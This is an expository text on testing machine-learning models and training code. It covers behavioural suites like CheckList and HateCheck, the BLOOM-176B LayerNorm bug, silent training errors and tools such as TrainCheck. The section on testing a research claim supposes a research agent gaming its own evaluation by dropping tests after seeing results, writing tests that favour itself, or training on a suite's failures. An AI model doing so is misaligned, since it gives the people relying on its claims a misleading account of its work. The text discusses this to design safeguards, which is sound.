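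She has one large advantage over a production team, since she normally has labels for both parts of the data. She can therefore measure the model's accuracy on the unusual rows immediately. She can also look for concept shift. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, do this by training one classifier to separate the datasets from the inputs alone and another from the inputs and labels together. They use the classifiers to estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, which divides into two parts:

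KL(inputs and labels) = KL(inputs) + KL(labels given inputs)

Subtracting the first classifier's estimate from the second's leaves the part of the shift due to a change in how the labels depend on the inputs. The test for this part also needs a good model of that dependence, or it may raise too many false alarms.

An alarm shows that two datasets differ, but this isn't enough to show that a conclusion is wrong. If a paper reports that a new method beats its baseline on MNIST's test images, the unusual sixes don't undermine the comparison, because both methods were tested on the same sixes. They matter more for a claim about how accurate the method will be on new handwriting.

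Passing a shift test is also weak evidence that the research is sound, because many research errors leave the training and test distributions alike. A badly tuned baseline, for example, doesn't change the data. Leakage can even make a pass more likely. If a fifth of the test rows also appear in the training data, the two sets become more similar, and the shift test is less likely to report a difference. An exact search for duplicate rows would find this leakage.

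## CheckList and behavioural tests for language models

A behavioural test runs a trained model on inputs built to probe one ability, such as understanding negation, and compares the outputs with what they should be. It can show what the model has learned from its data, which a shift test can't do because it compares datasets. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for writing behavioural tests for models that process language.

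CheckList starts from an empty table in which each row is an ability and each column is a type of test. The suggested abilities include vocabulary, negation, handling typos, recognizing names, following the order of events, and working out who did what to whom. Users add rows for their own task and leave a cell empty if no sensible test fits it.

### The three test types

Ribeiro and colleagues tested several sentiment models, which label text as positive, negative or neutral, on sentences about airlines.

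| Test type | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I didn't love the food." | Negative |
| Invariance | Change "San Jose" to "Denver" in a tweet | The same prediction as before |
| Directional expectation | Add "You are lame." to a tweet | A prediction no more positive than before |

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers, like a unit test. The other two types are forms of metamorphic testing, so they also work on unlabelled text. To ignore tiny shifts in probability, Ribeiro and colleagues counted an invariance pair as a failure only if the prediction changed and its probability changed by more than 0.1.

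Templates produce many examples at once. The first sentence in the table comes from the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", where each slot has a list of possible words. Five negations, ten verbs and ten nouns give 500 sentences. CheckList uses a language model to suggest words for a blank, and the user sorts them into lists. For "I really ___ the flight", the suggestions include "enjoyed" and "regret", which belong in different lists.

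The result of a test is a failure rate. Suppose a tester changes the place name in 500 tweets and the model fails on 30 of the pairs. The failure rate is 30/500 = 6%, and its standard error is

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 500) ≈ 0.011

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 4% to 8%. If the model had failed on none of the 500 pairs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

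These intervals assume that the examples are independent, which is reasonable for separate tweets but not for sentences from one template. If a model misreads one of the five negations, it fails on 100 of the 500 sentences. The formula gives an interval of about 16% to 24% for the failure rate, and adding more nouns to the template would make it narrower. But the tester has tried only five ways of negating a sentence, and the failure rate on five others could be very different.

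### Failures behind good benchmark scores

Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, along with two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. The research models had been trained on movie reviews, and on the usual benchmark BERT scored 92.7% and RoBERTa 94.8%. The table shows some of the failure rates.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
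|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Past opinion differs from present one | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |

These models are long out of date, but the gap between their test results and their benchmark scores is still instructive. The gap also appeared in other tasks. A version of BERT that scored well on a reading comprehension benchmark failed every time on questions such as "Who is not an actor?" about a text that gave two people's jobs.

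The researchers then invited the team behind Microsoft's service to a session of about five hours. The team already tested its model on public benchmarks and on its own sets for topics such as negation and emojis, and it added new examples after each bug. During the session, the team thought of about 30 tests, and there was time to implement about 20. These revealed many bugs that the team hadn't known about. The researchers didn't report how many, and they didn't compare the session with five hours of the team's usual testing.

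In a controlled study, eighteen people with experience in language processing had two hours to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. The six who received no guidance found an average of 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing. The six who received the list of abilities found 5.5, and the six who received both the list and the templates found 6.2. Participants rated their own bugs, but a new rater's totals were nearly identical.

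Most of the gain seems to have come from the list. Templates raised the average number of examples per test from 5 to 198, but with six people in each group, the difference between 5.5 bugs without templates and 6.2 with them could easily be due to chance. People in the unguided group each covered only about three abilities, against more than seven in the other groups. Generating more sentences doesn't help a tester find a negation bug if they never think to test negation.

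### Artificial sentences and wrong labels

One objection to templates is that people rarely write the kind of sentences they produce. Ribeiro and colleagues reply that simple sentences isolate an ability, while invariance and directional tests can use real text. They also intended CheckList to supplement benchmarks, not replace them. Their defence is fair when any competent model should be able to handle the sentence. But some failures come from a mismatch between the test and the model's training. BERT failed 94.6% of the tests on neutral sentences such as "That is a private aircraft", largely because its training data had only positive and negative labels.

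A suite can also contain mistakes. In CheckList's tests for duplicate questions, a model should treat "Is Rachel faithful to Christian?" and "Is Christian faithful to Rachel?" as different questions. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, report that the released version labelled such pairs as duplicates.

The same mistake may have affected the original results, where RoBERTa failed this test every time. In four related tests, its answers almost always fit the rule that two questions are duplicates only if their names or nouns come in the same order. A model following that rule would correctly call the questions about Rachel and Christian different, so the reported 100% failure rate probably comes from a labelling error.

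Directional tests can also be too easy to pass. One of them requires that adding a phrase such as "I used to think" not make a sentiment model more confident. The model that Luz de Araujo and Roth tested was already 97% confident on average, so its confidence had almost no room to rise. They add that confidence isn't the same as strength of feeling, because a model can be unsure about a strongly worded sentence that is hard to read.

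### Who chooses the abilities

The list of abilities depends on who writes it. *HateCheck*, a suite for models that detect hate speech, takes more of its list from people who deal with the problem. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 employees of 16 organizations that work on online hate, and reviewed earlier research. They collected 59 candidate abilities and kept 29 for which they could write short English examples with a clear answer. Five annotators then labelled each of the 3,901 examples. The researchers removed every template that had produced an example with too much disagreement, which left 3,728 examples.

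Several interviewees had complained that filters remove posts that quote hate speech to condemn it, and the tests confirmed this. Perspective, a commercial tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, correctly classified only 15.6% of such posts and only 3.8% of sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die". It correctly classified 98.6% of plain statements of hatred.

A second commercial tool, SiftNinja, correctly classified 96.2% of sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die". But it missed 91% of the hateful examples, so it did well on the harmless sentences mainly because it rarely labelled anything hateful. This problem shows up in HateCheck because the suite pairs its harmless examples with similar hateful ones. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) adapts the suite to ten languages and drops tests that don't carry over, such as those for slurs that a group has reclaimed.

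People are also worse at writing tests on behalf of others. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) asked 24 Americans, half progressive and half conservative, to find harmless political statements that a filter wrongly flagged as toxic. Each person wrote some statements for their own side and some for the other. Raters judged statements written for their own side, and were about twice as likely to say they might post one if its writer belonged to that side.

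### Training on the tests

A natural response to a model's failure is to train it on similar examples. *Checking HateCheck* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2022) tried this with BERT. The model improved on tests left out of training after it had trained on other tests of the same general ability. It didn't improve on abilities left out altogether, and it got worse on ordinary tweets.

Their 2023 study repeated the experiment with CheckList's suites for three tasks. The table shows the results of further training on a mixture of ordinary data and test examples. Each score is the harmonic mean of the model's pass rate on the suite and its score on ordinary data, so a model must do well on both to score highly.

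| Task | Before training on the suite | New examples of tests it trained on | Tests left out of training | Whole abilities left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 73 | 94 | 90 | 80 |
| Duplicate questions | 75 | 94 | 79 | 76 |
| Reading comprehension | 68 | 90 | 68 | 64 |

Training fixed the reading comprehension model's failures on the tests but didn't improve its wider ability. The sentiment model did improve on abilities it hadn't trained on, so training on a suite can help. Only a separate set of tests can show whether it did, since the third column alone makes all three models look fixed.

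Training on the suite alone harmed the models much more. The reading model's share of exactly correct answers on ordinary data fell from 84.6% to 3.8%, although it still scored almost perfectly on the suite's minimum functionality tests. A model that always gives the same answer passes every invariance test, and a sentiment model trained only on invariance and directional tests labelled 95% of ordinary reviews negative, when about 47% were.

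### Why a pass proves little

Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on a test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. Ribeiro and Lundberg's study shows how narrow that weakness can be. Microsoft's sentiment service had failed only 4% of CheckList's examples of clear praise and 0% of its examples of negated praise, but testers with a new tool soon found many failures on both. For example, the service correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but labelled "I really like this place" as neutral.

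The new tool, AdaTest, has a language model write the tests and a person judge them. The person starts with a few examples, and GPT-3 proposes dozens of similar ones. The program runs these on the model under test and sorts them by how close they come to failing. The person keeps the valid tests near the top, and these become the examples for the next round. In one series, the service's confidence that a complaint was positive rose from 0 for "This is not good" to 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

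Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. The people in the political study found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with a simpler interface, although they always used AdaTest second, after some practice. Because AdaTest searches for failures, a model's failure rate on its examples can't be used to estimate how often the model fails in general.

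Ribeiro and Lundberg also used AdaTest to check repairs. A sentiment model wrongly classified neutral statements about immigration as negative, so they trained it on corrected examples. The model then misclassified "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral, which they fixed with another round of testing and training. Repairs based on CheckList's templates often broke other tests in the suite, while those based on several rounds with AdaTest rarely did.

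### Suites for large language models

Researchers have since extended CheckList to machine translation, clinical text and many more languages, according to *AutoTestForge* (2025), which describes a tool that generates such tests automatically. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) includes the three test types in a library whose main checks run before training. Large language models are harder to test this way because they usually answer in free text, so a program has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

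*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) is the largest study of this kind. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier papers, such as the rule that a paraphrase should not change the answer. They ran about 560,000 tests of 36 of these relations on GPT-4 and two open models. The models violated the relation in 18% of tests.

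The researchers checked more than 900 of these violations by hand, and only 62% were real faults. In many of the false alarms, the program had changed the input too much. One "typing error" turned "capital" into "apitpul", which even a person might not recognize. *LLMORPH* (2026), a paper on the study's software, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. Testers therefore have to check a sample for each relation before they can trust an automatic failure rate.

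A model's answers can also be consistent but wrong. The datasets came with correct answers, so Cho and colleagues could count the wrong answers that the relations missed. The model's original answer was wrong but the relation held in about 27% of tests, and both the answer was wrong and the relation failed in about 10%. The relations therefore missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers, although some of these may have been acceptable answers that the dataset didn't list. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a test can fail because of the prompt, the surrounding software or the model's training, and the result alone doesn't show which.

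The models in that study are now old. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 current ones on 136 groups of four similar, easy questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from them are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

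where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying this figure for the four questions gives the group's score. If a model is right every time on three questions and five times out of six on the fourth, its ordinary accuracy is 23/24, or 96%, but its group score is 5/15, or 33%.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their group scores averaged 85.8%. If errors had been spread evenly, 97% accuracy would give a group score of about 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, so the errors must be concentrated in certain questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, so these scores don't measure reliability on easy questions in general.

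Even easy questions took a lot of checking. The researchers started with 315 groups and removed 64 because fewer than three of four people could answer the original question. They then removed 115 more, mostly for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task.

Language models can now write suites like these, but the suites they write need the same checking. A model may also write tests that favor itself. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) examines this self-bias in evaluations where a language model writes the prompts used to compare models.

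### Testing a research claim

Suppose a research agent develops a new way to train sentiment models and writes that the method "teaches the model to handle negation". The agent's evidence is a rise in average accuracy from 92.5% to 93.5%. This suggests that the method improves accuracy, but the extra correct answers might be on sentences without negation.

Accuracy on sentences that contain a negation would be better evidence but still not enough, even though the ML Test Score recommends checking this kind of subset. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, BERT was right on 91.5% of the benchmark's sentences with a negation, yet it failed 84.8% of the sentences that ended in "but it wasn't" or similar. A real review often contains other words that indicate the right answer, so a model can score well without understanding the negation.

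A behavioural suite can refute the agent's claim. If the new model fails most of 500 plain negated sentences with correct labels, it hasn't learned to handle negation, whatever its average accuracy. A pass is only one piece of evidence for the claim. To credit the new method, the agent also has to run the suite on the baseline, which may pass just as often. Running it on a trivial model that always gives the same answer would show which tests are too easy to pass.

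The agent should write tests for its own use while it develops the method, because they are an easy way to find bugs. But it shouldn't be the only author of the tests that support its claim. It knows which kinds of sentence the method handles well, it can drop a test after seeing the result, and it may build its own misunderstandings into the tests. A second copy of the same model, working separately, would avoid the first two problems but would probably have the same misunderstandings.

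Somebody else should therefore write the final suite from the wording of the claim, without seeing the new model's outputs. For negation, a person could list the constructions to cover, and a language model from another developer could fill in the examples. People then need to check a random sample of the labels, including those on examples that the new model passed. In AdaTest, the person mostly sees likely failures, so a wrong label can go unnoticed if the tested model gives the same wrong answer.

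The agent also must not have access to the suite until the method is final. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private for a similar reason. If the agent sees the failures and trains on them, the suite can no longer support the claim, and someone has to write new tests.

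## The BLOOM-176B bug and collections of silent training errors

A behavioural test can show that a finished model fails, but it rarely shows whether a bug in the training code caused the failure. Such bugs are also hard to notice during training, because engineers mostly watch the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and the loss can keep falling while something is wrong with the model. This happened with BLOOM-176B, an open language model with 176 billion weights that Hugging Face and a large group of volunteers trained in 2022.

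### Copies that stopped matching

Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* reports that training took about three and a half months on 384 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning. The model was too large for one GPU, so the engineers split it in several ways. One of these, tensor parallelism, cuts a layer into slices and puts each slice on a different GPU.

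GPUs that share a layer have to exchange results, which takes time, so the software leaves some small layers whole. In BLOOM these were the LayerNorm layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network and contain less than 1% of the weights. Each GPU in a group has its own copy. The copies start out the same and should receive the same updates, so they should stay identical throughout the run.

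Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, explain how the copies came apart. The fault was in gradient clipping, a precaution against very large updates. The gradient g determines how far each weight moves in a training step, and clipping shrinks it if its overall length ‖g‖ exceeds a limit c:

clipped g = g × min(1, c / ‖g‖)

The program first computes ‖g‖, which should count each weight once, so it has to skip the duplicate LayerNorm copies on every GPU but the first. It then shrinks the gradients, and here it has to include every copy. According to Jiang and colleagues' slides, the code wrongly skipped the duplicates when collecting the gradients to shrink. The first GPU therefore updated its LayerNorm layers with clipped gradients, while the other GPUs in the group used unclipped ones.

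Suppose the limit is 1 and the gradient's length is 4, so clipping should divide every gradient by 4. If the gradient for one LayerNorm weight is 0.4, the first GPU uses 0.1 and the others use 0.4. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 1 becomes 0.999 on the first GPU and 0.996 on the rest. The gap can grow each time clipping happens again, because the program never resynchronizes the copies.

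The loss looked normal, probably because each GPU kept using its own copy of each LayerNorm layer, and its slices of the other layers adapted to that copy. The mismatch matters only when somebody merges the slices into one file, which holds a single version of each LayerNorm layer. The team would have had to merge them at the end of training, or earlier if it changed how it divided the model.

The engineers noticed the bug after ten days, while they were investigating a different problem. The repair time is less clear. The paper by Jiang and colleagues gives nine further days in one place and 12 days for diagnosis and repair in another, while their slides give four days.

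The silent bug was in BF16Optimizer, a component of the DeepSpeed training library. A DeepSpeed developer had written it shortly before training began, because the loss of an earlier 104-billion-weight model, trained in a different number format, kept diverging. Hugging Face's article calls the training "surprisingly smooth and without major problems" and doesn't mention the mismatched copies. However, the team also published a detailed log of the issues it faced, which few teams do. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the model, mentions this log.

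### The cost of merging

Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model, with its layers split across four GPUs. They measured how much the loss rose when they merged the copies.

| Training steps | Rise in validation loss | Rise in test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 4,000 | 3.1% | 4.7% |

Random differences between training runs can't explain these rises, because each figure compares one model before and after merging. But the experiment measured the rises at only two points in time, and after 2,000 steps the rise on the test data was more than twice the rise on the validation data. The experiment shows that the damage is real and suggests that it grows, but not how much worse BLOOM would have been after three and a half months.

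A program that compared the copies after every step would have found the bug the first time clipping took effect. This check needs no outside reference because it compares the copies with each other. But it can miss a closely related fault, which *Plumbline* (2026) describes in a case with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where some normalization weights received eight times their proper gradient. The software added up the gradient across eight GPUs, then added up the eight identical totals. Every GPU would get the same wrong gradient, so the copies would still match. Finding this fault requires a comparison with a run that doesn't split the layers.

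Engineers at the financial data company Bloomberg also found a bug while looking for something else. *BloombergGPT* (2023) reports that the gradients of their language model had been growing for days, so they inspected individual LayerNorm weights and discovered that the program was applying weight decay to them. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, and these weights start at 1, so the program should have exempted them.

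### Three collections of silent errors

Individual cases can't show which kinds of silent error are typical, so several groups have collected and sorted reports. Jiang and colleagues looked for errors anywhere in training, including the user's own code, the framework (a library such as PyTorch that supplies the standard parts) and the hardware. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) covers only Keras, the simplified interface to Google's TensorFlow framework. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers PyTorch's compiler, which rewrites a model's code to make it run faster.

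| Collection | Reports searched | Errors kept | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | GitHub issues, forum posts, and papers and blogs about training | 88 with a known cause | User code 32%, framework 32%, mathematical operations 12%, hardware 12%, compiler 8%, other 4% |
| *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* | 1,168 closed GitHub issues about Keras | 77 that the researchers could reproduce | Kinds of wrong behaviour, with a scale for their impact on users |
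| Li and colleagues | 2,542 closed GitHub issues that mention the compiler | 116 that developers had confirmed and explained | Single operations 37.9%, memory 33.6%, the compiler's map of the model 19.8% |

The categories are based on different criteria. Jiang and colleagues sort errors by where the cause lies, so the BLOOM bug counts as a framework error. Their user errors include a training loop that never resets the gradient, which mixes each batch's gradient with those of earlier batches. In another case, the code resized images to 1,024 pixels a side instead of 224. The model still learned, but each step took much longer.

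Li and colleagues sort the bugs in a single component, the compiler, into subtypes. The most common subtype, at 21.6%, involves operations that overwrite data in place. If two variables refer to the same block of memory and the compiler fails to track this, changing one can silently change the other or fail to change it when it should. One compiler bug kept OLMo, an open language model, from training properly.

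A third approach is to sort errors by symptom. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extends earlier classifications to nine types, including wrong gradients, models that change when saved and reloaded, and results that differ between a CPU and a GPU. For training on many GPUs, *TTrace* (2025) separates wrong computation, wrong communication and missing communication. When communication is missing, for example, each GPU might keep its own partial sum because the program never adds the sums together.

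### Why the shares are not frequencies

It would be a mistake to conclude from the first row of the table that user code and frameworks cause equally many silent errors. An error only enters a collection if somebody notices it, finds the cause and reports it. If errors of type k occur N_k times, and a fraction r_k of them get that far, the share in the collection is

share of type k = N_k × r_k / (sum of N_j × r_j over all types)

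Suppose user code causes 1,000 silent errors and frameworks cause 50. If 1% of the user errors and 20% of the framework errors lead to a report, the collection has ten of each, even though user errors are 20 times as common.

The reporting rates probably differ in this direction. A framework bug affects many people, who can report it on a public page. A researcher who finds a mistake in her own script usually just fixes it, and if she never finds it, nobody else is likely to. Jiang and colleagues searched the issue trackers of popular libraries, and 70 of the 88 errors they collected came from GitHub issues. They kept only well-documented, impactful cases that looked reproducible, which is sensible for studying causes but excludes errors that nobody managed to explain.

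The compiler study shows how much the choice of reports can matter. Of the 1,582 issues about compiler bugs, 253 (16%) concerned wrong outputs. Of the 138 compiler issues that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority, 57 (41%) did. The two sets cover somewhat different periods, but the developers probably also gave wrong outputs higher priority because they are serious. Li and colleagues compare the 41% with 26.3% from an earlier study of other compilers, and take the difference as a sign that wrong outputs are a particular problem in PyTorch's compiler. The comparison is unfair if the earlier study wasn't limited to high-priority bugs.

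There is also direct evidence of unreported errors. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to adapt old bug reports into tests for similar functions, and found 31 new silent bugs in PyTorch, one of the most widely used libraries in the field. About 74% of them had been there for more than three years. Comparing CPU and GPU results, a common automatic check, could not have found 96% of them.

A framework bug appears once in a collection but may affect thousands of runs, or only those with a rare combination of settings, so even an accurate count of bugs would not show how many experiments were damaged. Estimating how often experiments go wrong would require closely examining a random sample of training runs, including those that looked fine. The collections are more useful as a source of test cases. A research agent that writes a new training script for every experiment should check especially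 carefully for errors in user code, whatever their share of the collected bugs, because no other users will find them.

### Faulty hardware

Figures for hardware errors are much closer to a true rate, because some companies monitor their machines continuously. Silent data corruption occurs when a chip returns a wrong result without warning. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Most of the incidents did not trigger the training software's own alarms, such as the check for invalid numbers.

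That is about one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. A job on 10,000 GPUs would have one roughly every eight days, but a one-day experiment on eight GPUs would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of one. The risk is concentrated, though, because the same faulty GPUs tend to fail again. A researcher who rents one could get wrong results repeatedly, while most others would never have the problem.

Testing the chips beforehand catches only some faults. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs, also at ByteDance. Only a quarter of the faults had shown up before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared after about a year. Zheng and colleagues found that synthetic stress tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs, while Lei and colleagues report that such tests catch about 70%. The difference may come from the choice of tests or GPUs. Both groups found that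 whether a fault appears can depend on the exact numbers in a calculation, so a GPU may pass a general test and still fail on a particular model.

Repeating a run can sometimes distinguish a hardware fault from a bug. Engineers at ByteDance started ten runs from the same saved model. The loss jumped at different steps in several runs and did not jump in the others. A bug in the code would more likely have caused a jump at the same step in every run.

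A normal loss doesn't rule out corruption either. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained identical models on healthy machines and on 15 machines that had failed tests. During pretraining, the main training on a large body of text, the losses stayed similar but the weights drifted apart. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, mostly gave similar results too, but the loss jumped on some machines, and in some cases this ruined the model.

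### Errors after training

A correctly trained model can still get a wrong score if the software that runs it has a bug. Researchers often run models with an inference engine, a program designed to generate answers quickly. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 90 silent errors from two popular engines, vLLM and SGLang, and analysed the 70 whose reports were closed. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was plausible text with worse benchmark scores. Like the collections of training errors, this one includes only errors that someone noticed and reported.

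In one case, vLLM lowered the score of Google's Gemma 3 model by nearly 30% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, without raising an error. Part of the model's attention mechanism, which controls how much of the earlier text it uses, was set up incorrectly. Developers spent months looking for the cause in the wrong places. On a question about the cost of a food order, the model gave the correct total of $29 in Hugging Face's Transformers library and $100 in vLLM. The vLLM answer was fluent and began with the right prices, so a reader could easily have blamed the model's arithmetic.

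Such a bug can produce a false research result. Suppose a researcher compares her new model with a Gemma 3 baseline, and the bug affects only Gemma 3. Her model will appear much better, and retraining it with other random seeds won't reveal the problem. If both models have the same architecture, the bug may lower both scores, but not necessarily by the same amount.

The researcher can run a sample of the test questions through a slower, simpler library and compare the answers. Developers compared frameworks in about half of the cases that Gu and colleagues studied. Small differences are normal, because engines round numbers to save time and memory. Gu and colleagues allow for this by also running the reference library at full precision, then computing

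error ratio = distance of the engine's output from the full-precision output / distance of the reference's low-precision output from the full-precision output

The denominator includes a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. If rounding alone moves the reference output by 0.02 and the engine's output differs from the reference by 0.021, the ratio is about 1 and rounding can explain the difference. If the engine's output differs by 0.3, the ratio is 15, and the researcher should look for a bug before she trusts the score.

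## Three tools that look for silent training errors

Engineers can check an inference engine against a slower library because the two should give nearly the same answers. They usually check training only against the expectation that the loss will fall smoothly. Three recent tools use stronger references. TrainCheck, which Jiang and colleagues built after collecting silent errors, learns rules from working training programs. torchtest2, by Gwardys, tests for properties nearly every model should have. Plumbline, which Amazon uses in production, compares each part of training with an independent version of the same calculation.

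| Tool | Reference | What the user needs | Faults it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrainCheck | Rules learned from working programs | Similar programs without known faults | Those in features the example programs don't use |
| torchtest2 | General properties of models | A model and one batch of data | Those outside the model, such as in the data pipeline |
| Plumbline | Official files, independent implementations and recalculated values | A trusted reference for each part | Those in parts that have no such reference |

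### Why a falling loss proves little

The loss measures how well a model fits its training data, so it can fall even when the data, the starting weights or some of the updates are wrong. In the conference talk *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, Jiang and Huang (2026) describe the signals engineers usually watch as coarse and noisy. Jiang and colleagues tested such signals by reproducing 20 real silent errors and running detectors for spikes, stalled progress and unusual values in the loss and accuracy. Together the detectors caught two of the errors, both in models that had stopped learning.

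Even with a correct run for comparison, the loss can take a long time to reveal an error. *TTrace* gives an example from Megatron-LM, a widely used framework for training large models. When the framework split a model across GPUs, a bug made it look up the wrong internal representations for some words. The loss took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3% from the loss of a correct run.

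TTrace found the same bug in 54 seconds. It runs one training step on several GPUs and compares the numbers inside the model with those from a trusted single-GPU program. Rounding also causes small differences, so TTrace first runs the trusted program twice, the second time with tiny random changes to the input, and uses the differences between the two runs to set how large a difference it will allow. It detected 11 known bugs and three new ones. According to *Plumbline*, a later version is called nnTrace.

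### TrainCheck learns rules from working programs

TrainCheck starts with a trace, a log of what a program does as it trains. The trace records calls to library functions, with their arguments and results. It also records changes to the model and to the optimizer, which is the part of the program that updates the weights. Each entry includes context such as the training step and the GPU. Saving every weight would be too slow, so TrainCheck saves a hash, a short code computed from the weights. Identical weights have the same hash, and in practice even a tiny difference changes it.

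The tool then searches the traces for five kinds of pattern, which Jiang and colleagues call relations.

| Relation | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Two values stay equal | Copies of a weight on different GPUs match |
| One event happens during another | A call to the optimizer's update function changes the model's weights |
| Calls occur together, in order | The program clears old gradients before it computes new ones |
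| An argument is always the same, or always different | Each process that loads data gets its own random seed |
| A function's output meets a condition | A function that prepares a batch returns as many items as it received |

Most rules hold only in some circumstances, so TrainCheck also looks for a precondition, which defines when the rule applies. In BLOOM-176B, the LayerNorm copies had to match across GPUs, but the slices of other layers did not. Suppose a trace from a healthy program contains one pair of matching weights and two pairs that differ. The matching weights are on different GPUs, are labeled as not split, and are in GPU memory. TrainCheck takes these three facts as a possible precondition, then drops the third because the pairs that differ are also in GPU memory. The remaining rule is that weights on different GPUs should match if they are labeled as not split.

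TrainCheck discards a rule if it can't find a precondition that separates the cases where the rule holds from those where it fails. A simpler method that kept only the rules that hold most often could have missed the BLOOM bug, because in the traces the requirement that weights match held in only one case for every 38 where it failed.

TrainCheck caught 18 of the 20 reproduced errors, using rules learned mainly from the libraries' official example programs. It caught each one no later than one step after the fault first took effect. The broken rule pointed to the exact cause in ten cases and came close in the other eight. One of the two missed errors made training stop early because the program had miscounted its total number of steps, and the other corrupted a saved copy of the model. TrainCheck couldn't detect either because it doesn't follow ordinary program variables.

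The researchers designed the five relations after studying earlier errors, and six of the 20 test cases came from that study. TrainCheck caught all six of those and 12 of the 14 new cases (86%).

Detection also depends on which programs supply the rules. The researchers repeated the test on the 18 errors the tool had caught, using rules from randomly chosen programs. The average detection rate was 91% with rules from two earlier versions of the same program under different settings, 82% with rules from two programs that did a similar job, and 76% with rules from five general tutorials. One error involved a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input to a few specialized parts of the network. Only one of the 15 available tutorials for the library involved trained such a model, so a random selection would usually contain no relevant rule.

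TrainCheck also helped find the causes of six previously unexplained bugs, and developers have fixed at least three of them. However, the researchers picked these cases from open reports, so users had already noticed that something was wrong. Three of the six made the program hang or raise an error. The result is therefore better evidence that the tool helps diagnose known problems than that it finds bugs nobody suspects.

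The researchers measured false alarms on 63 programs with no known bugs. The false alarm rate stayed below 2% when TrainCheck learned its rules from five or six programs, and below 5% with two or three. If this is a rate per rule, a healthy program checked against 100 rules would produce at most about two false alarms. The rate can be much higher when the rules come from a program unlike the one under test. In one of the six unexplained cases, a user had created the optimizer too early, so it updated weights that the model no longer used. With rules from a single, very different program, TrainCheck raised 100 alerts, of which 48 were irrelevant. Some of those were raised because the model lacked a type of layer it was never meant to have.

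With 100 rules in use, TrainCheck typically slowed training by less than 2%. In the worst case, a toy model took 1.6 times as long to train. Learning the rules took up to 38 hours in the largest test, but a team only has to do it once for a given set of examples. TrainCheck doesn't work with compiled PyTorch code. Because it stores hashes, it can show that two sets of weights differ but not by how much. It also depends on the example programs being correct, since a fault they all share could become part of a rule.

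### torchtest2 needs one batch

Some checks need only the model's own behaviour, which helps a researcher who is writing a new type of model and may have no similar program to learn from. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) describes an earlier tool of this kind, TheDeepChecker, whose developers listed common mistakes and worked out which property of a healthy program each one violates. torchtest2 applies the same idea to PyTorch models. It runs up to 18 checks on a single batch, usually in about a second, and then restores the model to its original state.

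One check in torchtest2 tests whether the examples in a batch affect one another. Given a batch of four images, for example, it runs the model, replaces the first image with a copy of the second, and runs the model again. The predictions for the other three images should not change. This check found a bug in GCViT, an image model in the popular timm library. The code matched information about one whole image with pieces of another, so a prediction could depend on which other images were in the batch. Outputs with an average size of 0.21 changed by up to 0.01. A researcher could get a different benchmark score by evaluating more images at a time.

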